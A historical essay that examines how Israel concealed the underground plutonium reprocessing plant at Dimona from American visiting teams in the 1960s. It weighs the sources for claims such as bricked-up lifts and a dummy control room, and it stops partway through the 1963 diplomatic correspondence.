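# How Israel hid plutonium reprocessing at Dimona from American visitors in the 1960s, and what the deception cost

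## Dimona, plutonium and the American visits

The Negev Nuclear Research Center is a reactor complex in the desert of southern Israel, usually called Dimona after the nearest town. Israel began building it with French help in the late 1950s. Between 1961 and 1969, small teams of American scientists visited, usually for one day at a time, to judge whether Israel meant to use it for nuclear weapons. The reactor could not supply a bomb without a plant to extract plutonium, and no team found the one Israel built underground. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that Israel finished the plant by 1965 and began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. Avner Cohen is a historian of the Israeli program, and William Burr directs nuclear documentation at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified papers. They write that Israel assembled its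 first two or three devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, using cores produced at Dimona.

### How the reactor makes plutonium

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons. To sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, but heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, absorbs very few, so a heavy-water reactor can run on unenriched uranium.

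Uranium-238 still captures some neutrons. Each atom that does so becomes uranium-239, which decays within about an hour into neptunium-239 and over the following days into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits as readily as uranium-235 and can form the core of a bomb. This happens in every reactor of this type, whatever its purpose. The first American visitors, Staebler and Croach, heard about a typical design. They came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the American agency then in charge of both nuclear weapons and civil reactors. Their 1961 report, *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr*, described a reactor giving 26 megawatts of heat, with natural-uranium fuel in aluminum cladding and heavy water as both moderator and coolant.

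The plutonium forms inside the fuel, thinly spread and mixed with intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. A later team's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) put the plutonium in 9.58 tonnes of used fuel at 5.1 kilograms, or about half a gram per kilogram, which is too dilute for a bomb core. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, operators can separate them chemically, which is far easier than separating two isotopes of the same element. This is reprocessing, which the documents also call chemical separation. In the standard method, Purex, operators dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent. The solvent draws off the uranium and plutonium, leaving the radioactive fragments behind, and a further step separates the two metals. The operators have to do all of this by remote control behind thick shielding,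 and the process leaves highly radioactive liquid waste.

A reactor proved little about intentions, since it could train engineers or supply a weapons program. A reprocessing plant big enough for the reactor's whole output was much harder to explain in a country with no nuclear power stations. American officials called it the "missing link", according to *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), the Jewish Virtual Library's copy of a National Security Archive posting edited by Cohen and Burr. American analysts believed that Israel had no such plant and would need a new political decision, then about two years, to build one. On that reasoning, yearly visits could give enough warning, because a team would see the plant under construction before it produced anything. But the premise was wrong, because the plant had been in the design from the start.

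The size of a reprocessing plant mattered as well as its existence. Israel openly told the 1961 visitors that it planned a pilot plant to reprocess one kilogram of fuel a day, which caused little alarm because the plant would be so small.

A **megawatt-day** is the heat a reactor gives off in a day at one megawatt; at its design power, Dimona's reactor produced 26 of them daily. For each one, the reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium, so the total gives a rough estimate of how much plutonium it has made. **Burnup** is the number of megawatt-days drawn from each tonne of fuel. The report of the January 1965 visit, which AEC manager Brown forwarded to Congress (Brown 1965), gives 1,700 megawatt-days from 8.35 tonnes, or roughly 200 per tonne. Low burnup is better for making weapons because the longer fuel stays in the reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron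 and becomes plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons that can set off a weapon too early. Weapons makers therefore remove fuel early, even though leaving it in longer would produce more energy.

According to the U.S. Inspection Team's *Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964), the Israelis expected a burnup of about 1,000 megawatt-days per ton. At that rate, a 26-megawatt reactor running at full power would use about 26 kilograms of fuel a day, and the pilot plant could have handled one kilogram a day. The Israelis said that by 1964 they had postponed even that plant indefinitely.

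A **material balance** compares the uranium on a site's books with the uranium that inspectors can find there. A gap is a sign that some has gone elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) listed 40.96 tonnes received and 40.98 tonnes found or estimated. **Yellowcake** is the concentrate that mills make from uranium ore. In 1964 the Israelis hoped to turn some 20 tons of yellowcake into about ten tons of metal, one full load for the reactor. Israel had also secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of yellowcake from Argentina, enough at the same ratio for four or five loads, and the visitors never found out where it was.

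### The French agreement, the site and its discovery

Israel looked to the United States for a reactor before it turned to France. In 1955 and 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, sounded out American officials about a 10-megawatt reactor using natural uranium and heavy water. The Americans insisted on strict controls because such a reactor had "plutonium production capabilities", and Bergmann dropped the idea. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how the French deal came about. Shimon Peres, the young director general of the defense ministry, wanted a single foreign supplier to provide as complete a package as possible. In September 1956 the French and Israeli commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. Political leaders approved the deal a month later at Sèvres, during the secret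 conference to plan the Suez campaign. The secret agreement of 1957 went much further and led to the complex at Dimona.

Accounts differ on whether that agreement covered the reprocessing plant. Cohen and Burr's 2025 article treats the plant as part of the French-Israeli deal. According to their more exact 2020 posting, Israel bought it in a separate transaction with a French company, Saint-Gobain, which kept working after President Charles de Gaulle officially ended his government's part in the project in 1960. The separate contract fits what French ministers told Washington. In December 1960 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, said that France would supply the raw materials and receive any plutonium the reactor made. Israel would not have needed a reprocessing plant under those terms.

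The hosts told Staebler and Croach that they had broken ground in 1959, but Cohen and Burr say excavation began at least two years before the Americans noticed it in late 1960, so in 1958 or earlier. Norway supplied the heavy water under a secret June 1959 agreement that routed the sale through Britain. Meanwhile, Israel was openly building a much smaller reactor at Nahal Soreq with American help. Cohen and Burr regard that reactor as camouflage for Dimona. Dimona's reactor sustained its first chain reaction on 26 December 1963 and began a three-month trial at design power in December 1964.

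American diplomats first heard of the site around late July 1960 from an American businessman, who had learned of it from an Israeli oil executive and understood it to be a power reactor. Israeli officials described it in several other ways over the next months. On 8 December a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment, concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the project. Burr and Cohen (2024) point out in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that a committee report six days earlier had gone further and named a reprocessing plant. The news then leaked to the press. On 21 December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion confirmed to Israel's parliament that a reactor was under construction and said that it was for research. President Eisenhower's advisers had already discussed asking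 Israel to admit outside scientists. John F. Kennedy inherited the request and made Israel's agreement a condition of normal relations.

### The visits

The Americans wanted inspections, but Israel would allow only "visits". The press agency JTA explained at the time, in *U.S. Experts Find Israel Reactor Is Not Producing Atomic Weapons*, that the word was used because Israel refused to let any foreign power officially inspect its atomic installations.

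Two of these visits came before any regular arrangement. Staebler and Croach visited on a Saturday in May 1961, when the site was idle. In September 1962, two AEC scientists who had been inspecting the Soreq reactor were returning from a trip to the Dead Sea when their hosts "spontaneously" proposed a stop at Dimona. Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, put the tour at 40 to 45 minutes, too short to see the whole installation. Kennedy pressed for a firmer arrangement in 1963, and Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, accepted periodic visits in principle. The last recorded visit was in July 1969. A memorandum on it, summarized in the National Security Archive's *Americans Visit Dimona*, mainly describes the team's frustration with the rules.

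| Date at Dimona | Team | Time on site | Conclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1961 | Ulysses Staebler and J. W. Croach, AEC | Began about 11:00 | A research reactor, as Israel had described it | Staebler and Croach; Cohen and Burr |
| 26 September 1962 | Two AEC scientists | 40 to 45 minutes | A research reactor, not a production reactor | Cohen and Burr |
| 18 January 1964 | Staebler; Cook of American Machine and Foundry; a member from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Over 11 hours | Research is the present intention; no working reprocessing plant | U.S. Inspection Team; Jewish Virtual Library |
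| 30 January 1965 | Staebler; Clyde McClelland, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; Floyd Culler, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | About 10½ hours | No near-term possibility of a weapons program | Brown |
| 2 April 1966 | Three men, one of them a repeat visitor | 10¾ hours (8:00 to 18:45) | No evidence of weapons production; deception possible but unlikely | Atomic Energy Commission |
| 22 April 1967 | Unnamed; two repeat visitors | Not stated | No reprocessing plant exists or is under construction | *Preliminary Report* |
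| 1968 | Not established | Not established | A visit is likely but undated | |
| July 1969 | Not established | Not established | Washington will not back a real "inspection" effort | National Security Archive |

Edwin Kintner, a nuclear engineer at the AEC, served on at least two teams, according to the summary of *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller* (1994). He does not fit the rosters of 1961, 1964 or 1965, so he belongs on teams from other years.

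Cohen and Burr have given two totals for the visits. Their 2020 posting counts nine teams, while their 2025 article counts eight visits, seven of them after Israel gave way to Kennedy in 1963. That leaves one visit before 1964, which the article dates to May 1961, so it apparently omits the brief tour of September 1962. Including the tour would bring the total to nine, and there are good reasons to do so. The 2020 posting names the 1962 team among the predecessors of the 1964 one, and Washington made official use of what the team saw. An American message to embassies, included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, said the latest observations "again confirm" Israel's account of Dimona as peaceful.

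This explains why the totals differ but doesn't prove either. Both totals require seven visits from 1964 to 1969, but the documents behind the table date only five. A sixth probably took place in 1968, since JTA describes the visits as annual. In all, seven visits have firm dates, an eighth is probable, and only Cohen and Burr's account supports a ninth.

Any of these figures falls well short of what the Americans had thought they needed. Another message in the same collection gives the conditions under which the agencies concerned agreed, in 1963, that they could be "reasonably sure" of how Israel was using Dimona. They wanted a visit in June or July 1963, a second in June 1964 and one every six months after that, with enough time on site and access to every part of it, as well as to any related plant elsewhere. They argued that the first visit had to come before the reactor started up,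 because operation would make parts of the structure inaccessible, but it took place 23 days after startup. The 1964 team did not think this had done much harm. The next gaps between visits were twelve, fourteen and twelve months. The three visits after 1963 whose length is known lasted a little over 32 hours in total, at a complex that employed 1,200 people by 1966.

The visits ended after President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969. Under it, JTA reported, Israel would not test a weapon or publicly disclose its capability, and the United States would not press it. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

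Because of that policy, only a few Israeli official papers have come out, some by accident, and most of the record consists of declassified American documents and the testimony of French and Israeli participants. The American documents are good evidence of what the visitors saw and heard, but not of what was under the site. The participants knew more, but most of them spoke decades later. The assembly of the 1967 devices became public only in 2017, when a key participant's account appeared after his death. The American record is also incomplete, because the full report on the April 1967 visit, about six weeks before the Six-Day War, remains classified.

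## What people who knew the hidden plant have said

Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician who had worked in the underground plant, gave the first detailed description of it. The London *Sunday Times* printed his testimony on 5 October 1986, when he was 31. He had lost his job at Dimona the year before and had taken about 60 photographs inside. The front-page story, *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), described a factory under the desert that had been producing atomic warheads for twenty years.

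The paper's reporters questioned Vanunu for four weeks before publishing. They asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, to look for scientific mistakes in Vanunu's story. Barnaby called it "totally convincing". Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript and was also convinced. Israel would confirm only that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. Shimon Peres, by then prime minister, told his cabinet that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, according to JTA's *Peres* (1986).

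In *The Samson Option*, the American reporter Seymour Hersh (1991) adds that an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, lured Vanunu to Rome a few days before the story appeared. Vanunu told his family that his captors drugged him there and took him to Israel by ship. In March 1988 a court sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. Israel's effort to capture and imprison him suggests that the building he described was real.

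### The plant

The plant's official name was Machon 2 (*machon* is Hebrew for institute), and the staff called it the Tunnel. Hersh gives the fullest description, because he obtained some of the newspaper's unpublished interview notes and checked the layout of the site with Israeli officials. A visitor would have seen a windowless two-storey block, 80 feet by 200, a few hundred feet from the reactor. It held a canteen, showers, a few offices, some storage space and an air filtration plant. Its walls were thicker than an ordinary building's, but that was normal so close to a reactor. Six more levels lay underneath, going down to about 80 feet. Only 150 of the site's 2,700 employees worked there in Vanunu's time, and they needed a special pass.

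Used fuel rods cooled in tanks of water for weeks before going to the production hall, which took up the top four underground levels. Operators there extracted the plutonium by remote control. Staff monitored the hall from a large control room. Technicians called its observation area "Golda's Balcony" after Golda Meir, who often visited after she became prime minister in 1969. On the fifth level, workers shaped plutonium metal into the hemispheres of bomb cores inside sealed boxes filled with argon, a gas that does not react with the metal. Vanunu was not allowed on that level but got hold of a key. The radioactive waste went to a separate building, Machon 4.

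Vanunu's production figures can be checked against one another. He said that the plant produced 1.2 kilograms of plutonium a week for 34 weeks a year, which makes about 41 kilograms; Hounam printed 40. He also said that dissolved fuel flowed at a standard rate of 20.9 litres an hour and contained 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium per litre. That comes to about 3.7 grams an hour, or 0.6 kilograms a week. But he said that the real flow was normally well above standard, and at 1.75 times the standard rate the plant would have made about 37 kilograms a year, the upper figure in Hersh. That is within about a tenth of the total calculated from weekly output. An impostor would have had trouble inventing figures this consistent, which a technician could have read from the instruments.

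Each litre contained 450 grams of uranium, so the standard flow carried about 225 kilograms of uranium a day, far more than anything Israel had admitted to. The pilot plant that the hosts openly described in 1961 would have handled one kilogram a day.

Accounts based on Vanunu agree about where the plant was. Glaser and Miller (2011), for example, put it in Machon 2, a building separate from the reactor, with two floors above ground and six below. Kessler (2025), in *How Israel deceived the United States about its nuclear weapons program*, puts it beneath the reactor. That is probably a mistake, and it matters a little because a plant under a different building needed its own disguise.

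### What Vanunu could know about the 1960s

Vanunu started work at Dimona in August 1977, eight years after the last American visit. He had been a schoolboy during the years of regular visits. He could describe what was in Machon 2 between 1977 and 1985 from his own experience, but anything he knew about when the plant opened or how the staff had hidden it could only have come from older colleagues.

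Some of what Vanunu photographed was also added later. He told the newspaper that he went to work in a lithium plant in 1980, that a large tritium unit opened in 1984 and that the reactor received extra cooling while he was there. Tritium and lithium are used in more advanced weapons, and nothing in his account indicates that those later units were in the building the Americans walked past. The extraction equipment is easier to date because Hounam reported that it was French, which links the plant Vanunu photographed to the one that a French company contracted to build.

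Hounam wrote that Israel had possessed the factory for more than two decades and had hidden it from spy satellites and from the inspectors of the 1960s "by burying it beneath an innocuous little used building". He listed this among the points that Vanunu's testimony and photographs confirmed, although Vanunu could only have known about the 1960s secondhand. Hounam did not describe any bricked-up lifts, false walls or dummy control room in his front-page story.

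### The French sources and the Saint-Gobain contract

A week later, Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, confirmed that the plant had been planned from the start. According to the Jewish Virtual Library posting's summary, he said the planners had conceived Dimona as a complete weapons complex and included a large underground reprocessing plant in its master plan. Perrin was in office when France and Israel made their agreement, so he knew the design in a way that Vanunu could not. He had less reason to know what the Israelis did inside after the French handed it over. His admission also embarrassed his country, which makes it more believable.

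The details of the contract come from *Les Deux Bombes*, a book by the French investigative journalist Pierre Péan. The Jewish Virtual Library posting relies on a single chapter of the book for its claims that Israel bought the plant from Saint-Gobain in a deal separate from the official one, that the plant was the last part of the complex to be finished, around 1965 after some delays, and that Israel began producing plutonium in 1966. The posting identifies the builder as Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles.

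It is unclear whether Péan's informants spoke before Vanunu did, because sources disagree about when Péan's book was published. The posting gives 1991, while the notes to Cohen and Miller's interview with the AEC engineer Edwin Kintner give 1981. The passages on the contract could have drawn on Vanunu if they first appeared in 1991, but if they were already in print in 1981, they were independent of him and the two accounts support each other.

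A separate contract was clearly useful for hiding the plant. Cohen and Burr call the plant the deeper of two secrets, because the Franco-Israeli agreement was itself confidential and very few of the people who knew about it also knew about the plant. Kessler writes that the parties did not put the plans for the plant on paper. That may be true of the two governments, but a company that dug out and equipped six underground levels must have had drawings.

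Péan's dates have some outside support. In 1994 Marvin Miller, Cohen's colleague at MIT, told Kintner that American intelligence made him "fairly sure" the plant had started up in 1966. Hersh writes that French construction firms resumed work on it in about 1962 and finished three years later, though he may have used the same French sources as Péan. The testimony of Elie Geisler, a former Israeli atomic official, is more telling. In The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'*, Geisler recalls guarding a plutonium core during the war of June 1967. A core requires kilograms of separated plutonium, so if he is right, some plant had been running for a good while before that, though his account does not prove which one.

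Another, weaker sign of activity in 1966 is a reported radiation accident. The Israeli filmmaker Orna Ben Dor's two-part television documentary, *The Dark Secret of the Dimona Reactor*, covered radiation accidents among the workers. According to Middle East Eye's *Dimona Israel's Little Hiroshima* (2015), the accidents together exposed hundreds of people, and the most serious happened in 1966. A new reprocessing plant in its first year would be a likely place for such an accident, but workers at a reactor site can be exposed to radiation in other ways.

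The best evidence that the plant existed during the visits is an Israeli document from the time. On 6 September 1963 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol met some of his ministers to discuss the American request. He told them he was afraid that the visiting scientists would discover the reprocessing plant, then under construction. The discovery would reveal Israel's military purpose and show the American president that Eshkol had lied to him. The record of the meeting is one of the papers that became public by accident, and the Jewish Virtual Library posting cites it from Cohen's research. The record establishes that the plant was there, that Eshkol knew about it and that he meant to keep it from the visitors, but it does not describe how he planned to do so.

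Hersh also reports that after Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin boasted that they had also destroyed a secret weapons plant forty metres beneath it. Iraq had no such plant. Unnamed Israeli officials told Hersh that Begin had visited the underground levels at Dimona and had just read a memorandum about them, and they guessed that he had confused the two sites. If they were right, Begin gave away the secret five years before Vanunu did.

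### Bricked-up lifts and false walls

The simplest disguise was the building on top of the plant, and it also has the strongest evidence, since Vanunu worked in it. There was a precedent from 1946, when the Jewish underground dug a bullet factory, now a museum, beneath a kibbutz next to a British army base. Abraham Feinberg, an American fundraiser who had helped pay for such operations, told Hersh that workers coming off shift muddied their shoes and sat under sunlamps to look like farmers, while British soldiers used the kibbutz's bakery and laundry. The factory shows that some of Israel's founders had experience with this kind of concealment, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure was used at Dimona.

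As soon as Cohen and Miller told Kintner about the plant, which had six underground levels, he said "there had to be shafts and accesses to it." Hersh writes that a bank of lifts opened on to the top floor and that the staff "routinely bricked over" them before letting foreign visitors into the building. He names no source for this and did not see it himself. He may have found it in the *Sunday Times* notes, in which case Vanunu was passing on what older workers had told him, or he may have heard it from one of his Israeli informants.

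Hersh's one piece of supporting evidence is that Floyd Culler, the Oak Ridge chemist who took part in the visits from 1965 to 1968, had noted freshly plastered and painted walls at Dimona in his official reports. Hersh does not say which report, or which building the walls were in. Kintner, who remembered writing the whole report with Culler in a locked room at the embassy in Rome, told Cohen and Miller that he recalled nothing of the kind.

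Kintner's memory is a poor test, however. He wrongly recalled being on the first two visits and each team having five or six members. He was certainly not with Culler in January 1965, so he could not speak for that year's report. But fresh plaster would have meant little at a site where construction had barely finished.

The account of the new plaster has become more specific with retelling. Hersh put it somewhere "inside Dimona". Three years later Miller, paraphrasing the book for Kintner, placed it in the building that hid the plant and said it covered the lifts. In 2025 Kessler wrote, without giving a source, that the Israelis "had built fake walls around the elevators". He quotes Hersh in the next paragraph, so the fake walls are most likely the bricked-up lifts described differently, not a second disguise or an independent report of the first.

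The story is nonetheless plausible. The plant was under construction until about 1965, so sealing the lifts for a day or two before then would have interrupted only the builders. Once the plant was running, its operators would have had to use another entrance or stop work, and Hersh does not say which they did.

### The dummy control room

The most elaborate disguise Hersh describes is a false control room. He says the Israelis built it from French plans and fitted it with false panels and computer-driven instruments that appeared to show a 24-megawatt reactor at full output. Technicians held long practice sessions there. During the visits a few engineers watched the machinery from a hidden space in case something went wrong.

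The purpose of the false dials was to make visitors count too few megawatt-days and so underestimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made. (The reactor's true power remains in dispute.) All the readings had to agree with one another, because an engineer could use the panel to calculate the reactor's heat output by multiplying the coolant's flow by its rise in temperature and its heat capacity. This explains why the story involves a computer and rehearsals.

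Hersh names nobody who saw the false control room. Feinberg told him that the Israelis had given the inspectors "a scam job", but did not claim to have been there. Feinberg's part was to warn the Israelis that Kennedy would insist on an inspection. Culler, who is sometimes taken as a witness because he appears in the same pages, learned of the false room from Hersh. He seemed surprised but not shocked, and said it was feasible because operators all over the world trained on simulated control rooms.

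Some support comes from the 1994 interview with Kintner, in which Miller said that French, Israeli "as well as now American sources" had described a reactor simulator that made the instruments show about 25 megawatts when the true power was well above that. Miller spoke as if he and Cohen had their own sources, and the transcript's editors cut several passages to protect confidential sources. But he named none of them, and Hersh's book had been out for three years, so some of them may have been repeating it.

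Miller's version also differs slightly from Hersh's. At one point in the interview, Miller seems to mean that a simulator fed false signals to the real control room, which would have been easier than building a second one. At another, he speaks of a control room that the Israelis "made". Kintner was not persuaded by either idea. He pointed out that nobody can fake Cherenkov radiation, the blue glow of highly radioactive fuel under water, which he had seen in the storage pool. Miller conceded the point about the pool, but it does not affect the story about the instruments, because the glow does not show what the reactor's power had been on a given day. Kintner also said that the reactor was shut down when he was there, in which case the Israelis would have had little to hide on the dials.

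Hersh's timing cannot be right. He says David Ben-Gurion had the room prepared for the first inspections, but Ben-Gurion resigned in June 1963, six months before the reactor first ran, and the visitors of 1961 and 1962 knew they were looking at a building site. A display of full power would have made no sense before the trial that began in December 1964. If the room existed, it was probably meant for the visit of January 1965 and later ones.

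Cohen and Burr, writing in 2025, are more careful. They say the Israelis camouflaged "other components at the Dimona site" besides the plant, to give a false picture of the reactor and its use. They do not mention a false control room, although Cohen had discussed one with Kintner three decades earlier.

### People who took part

Only one person in Hersh's account describes taking part in the deception, a former Israeli official who interpreted for an American team and called himself "part of the cover-up team". He said that when an engineer began to say too much, he would tell the engineer in conversational Hebrew not to answer, and the Americans would assume he was translating. His testimony is first-hand, but Hersh does not name him or give the year.

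The trick depended on the visitors not understanding Hebrew, and Hersh states that none of them did. But Kintner told Cohen and Miller that one of his colleagues, a man from Oak Ridge whose name he had forgotten, was "an excellent translator". Neither account is strong enough to rule out the other, and both could be true of different years.

Israel Dostrovsky, who ran Israel's atomic energy commission at the time, has confirmed the anxiety behind such precautions. In *Edwin E. Kintner*, Cohen recalls Dostrovsky confiding that he had thought Kintner the most "dangerous" member of the American team. Cohen takes this to mean that the Israelis feared Kintner's persistence would lead him to the underground plant. Cohen's account of the remark does not include what the hosts did about him.

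Later testimony has mostly dealt with other parts of the program. In 2025 Israel's public broadcaster showed *The Atom and Me*, a three-part series built around interviews with Benjamin Blumberg. He had headed Lakam, the secret agency that obtained materials and technology for the bomb, and he agreed to talk on condition that the interviews not air before his death. Gilinsky and Weiss, who both appear in the series, say in *The U.S. hypocrisy about Israel's nuclear weapons must stop* (2025) that it covers uranium missing from an American plant, smuggled switches for bombs and a suspected nuclear test in 1979. Israeli censors approved all of it. In describing the series, Gilinsky and Weiss don't mention how the staff at Dimona prepared for the Americans.

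### The weeks of preparation

Cohen and Burr write that before any American team arrived, "Dimona personnel invested weeks of efforts to make the deception believable". They give no source for the figure. They then say that newly released reports of the visits help explain how the Israelis did it. But Americans wrote those reports, and an American who spent one day at the site could not have known what the staff had been doing in the weeks before.

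The claim that the practice lasted weeks more likely rests on Cohen's own interviews. He has questioned Israeli nuclear officials for decades, including Dostrovsky, and the cuts in the Kintner transcript show that he protects some informants. The closest published description is Hersh's "extensive practice sessions", which gives no duration. The claim therefore depends on Cohen's authority as a historian, since he is well placed to know but has not shown his evidence.

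The Israelis had enough time for long preparation before at least two of the visits. They issued the invitation for the first regular visit on 5 December 1963, and the team reached Dimona about six weeks later, on 18 January 1964. For the next visit, Eshkol set the date around 6 December 1964, nearly eight weeks ahead. The September 1962 tour fits less well, because the hosts suggested it on the way back from the Dead Sea. Either that tour had no long preparation, or the hosts had planned the seemingly spontaneous invitation.

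### How far to trust Hersh

Much of what people believe about the disguises comes from two passages in one book by Hersh. He did not travel to Israel for his research, and he names no witness in the text for the lifts or the control room. He also gets some facts about the visits wrong. He dates the reactor's start-up to 1962, more than a year too early, and says Culler led an inspection that year, though Culler first went in 1965. He says the teams spent days at Dimona, but each visit lasted one day. When Kintner heard the account of the disguises from Miller, he complained of "super-spy kind of things being dreamed up".

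In an author's note, Hersh defends his decision to interview Israelis abroad. He says that Israel subjects all journalists to military censorship, which he could not submit to, and that the Israelis willing to talk were more open in Washington, New York or Europe. He adds that they were not critics of the bomb and would not have felt safe without it.

That is a fair answer to the complaint that he stayed away. It also removes one motive for invention, since his informants had no wish to discredit the program, though they might still have enjoyed telling an American how thoroughly they had fooled his countrymen. It does not support the two passages that lack a witness. His wrong dates do not show that the disguises were invented, because a reporter can get the year of a real event wrong. His account of the plant itself is much stronger, because Vanunu's notes and photographs support it.

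In the table, "documented" means a photograph or a document from the time supports the detail. "First-hand" means the detail comes from someone in a position to see or know it, and "second-hand" means a writer reports it without identifying such a person.

| Detail | Who reported it | Did that person see or know it directly? | Independent support | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant on six levels under a separate building | Vanunu | Yes, from 1977 to 1985 | His photographs; Perrin on the original plan | Documented for Vanunu's years |
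| Plant under construction in 1963, with intent to hide it | Eshkol, to his ministers | Yes | Perrin; Péan | Documented |
| Plant included in the original design | Perrin | Yes, as French high commissioner | Péan | First-hand |
| Separate contract with Saint-Gobain | Péan, from French sources | No | None identified | Second-hand |
| Completion around 1965, plutonium from 1966 | Péan, from French sources | No | Miller on American intelligence; Geisler's core in 1967 | Second-hand, with first-hand support for a core by June 1967 |
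| Lifts bricked up before visits | Hersh | No | Fresh plaster that Culler reportedly noted; Kintner did not recall it | Second-hand |
| False walls around the lifts | Kessler | No | Probably the same claim as the bricked-up lifts | Second-hand |
| Dummy control room with false instruments | Hersh | No | Miller's unnamed sources on a simulator | Second-hand |
| Interpreter who silenced engineers in Hebrew | Unnamed former official, to Hersh | Yes | None; Kintner recalled an American translator | First-hand, but anonymous |
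| Israeli fear of Kintner in particular | Dostrovsky, to Cohen | Yes | None needed for his own opinion | First-hand, through Cohen |
| Weeks of preparation before each team | Cohen and Burr | No | Six to eight weeks' notice in 1964 and 1965 | Second-hand |

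## Diplomatic papers on the cover stories and the terms of the visits

Until American scientists visited Dimona, Israeli officials only had to explain what the site was when diplomats asked, and did not need to disguise its interior. American diplomatic papers record at least seven of their answers from 1960 alone.

### From textile plant to research reactor

The best-known cover story is that the Dimona site was a textile plant. In September 1960 Addy Cohen, who ran the foreign aid office at Israel's Treasury, took Ambassador Ogden Reid and some of his staff on a helicopter tour of the Negev. When one of the Americans asked about a large construction site, Addy Cohen replied, "Why, that's a textile plant." Avner Cohen and William Burr found the exchange in two American documents and asked him about it in 2015, when he was 87. He said that the question had caught him unprepared and that he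 improvised, thinking of a textile plant at Dimona designed by an architect related to his wife.

Addy Cohen had put it differently in December 1960, when he told American diplomats that "that was our story at the time", which sounds like a line that officials had agreed on. The telegram reporting his words also dates his use of the story to February 1960. If that date is right, he was not improvising in September, but the embassy may have got the month wrong. On the other hand, the explanations that Cohen and other liaison officers gave varied more than an agreed story would have. Murat Williams, the embassy's deputy head, listed a textile factory, a metallurgical research center, a weather station and part of a new university.

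Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer who visited in November 1960 as a guest of Israel's atomic energy commission, heard that the site was an agricultural experiment station. Eliezer Preminger, the director general of the development ministry, gave the most truthful answer when he told the head of the American aid mission that it was a "military installation" and suggested asking the military attaché. By then American and British attachés were photographing the site, and their pictures clearly showed a reactor dome.

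The small American-supplied reactor at Soreq had already helped hide Dimona once. In April 1958 Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental reactor" within about two and a half years. American intelligence assumed he meant Soreq. Cohen and Burr are unsure whether he was hinting at Dimona or trying to confuse the diplomat. Bergmann had a reputation for being careless with secrets, which was apparently one reason Peres kept him out of most of the project.

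In late November 1960 the AEC's representative in Paris also questioned an official of the French atomic energy commission, who "stated flatly" that the commission was not helping Israel to build a nuclear power reactor. He added that no French company could be doing so either, because it would have needed the commission's permission. Dimona's reactor was not designed to generate electricity, so the denial was literally true. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* nevertheless calls it a deliberate effort to mislead. Cohen and Burr were later more cautious, because the French had kept the project secret even within the commission and the official may not have known about it. But on 16 December Couve de Murville told the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, that France had helped Israel build a copy of the French reactor at Marcoule, where France made plutonium for its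 own weapons.

Israel first intended to announce a power reactor. Bergmann told Gomberg in November that Ben-Gurion would do so in about three weeks. Senior American officials agreed that the cover story "would not be successful for long". But on 20 December the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, answered Herter's questions by describing a 24-megawatt research reactor with "no industrial importance". He said it would be a step towards power stations that Israel might build later, and that students from friendly countries could use it.

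Ben-Gurion told parliament much the same the next day, saying that the reactor was "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Three days later he spoke to Reid about the Negev's need for electricity. When Reid asked whether the reactor would supply any, Ben-Gurion said no, it was for research and training.

Ben-Gurion's account of the reactor lasted through all the visits. He had admitted everything a camera could show, so photographs could not disprove it. Only the reactor's purpose and the underground plant were still secret, and a claim about purpose is much harder to disprove than a claim that a domed building is a textile factory.

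State Department officials found his answers "evasive" and complained privately of a "clearly apparent lack of candor", but in public they welcomed his statement. Many did not believe it, according to *Dimona Revealed*, but thought a political commitment would restrain Israel in future. Ten days after Kennedy took office, his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told him in a memorandum, described by the National Security Archive, that Ben-Gurion had given "categoric assurances" that Israel had no plans for atomic weapons.

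The Israelis were less consistent about reprocessing. They announced the pilot plant, said in 1962 that they had no plans for one, and then postponed it. The National Security Archive (2019), which published these statements with the leaders' letters of 1963, leaves open whether the Israelis talked about the pilot plant to distract the Americans from the real one.

### The letters of 1963

The hurried tour of 1962 convinced American officials that they needed regular visits. On 2 April 1963 Ambassador Walworth Barbour asked Ben-Gurion for two visits a year with full access. When Barbour mentioned how short the last tour had been, Golda Meir, then foreign minister, said the Americans had chosen to keep it short, but Barbour disagreed.

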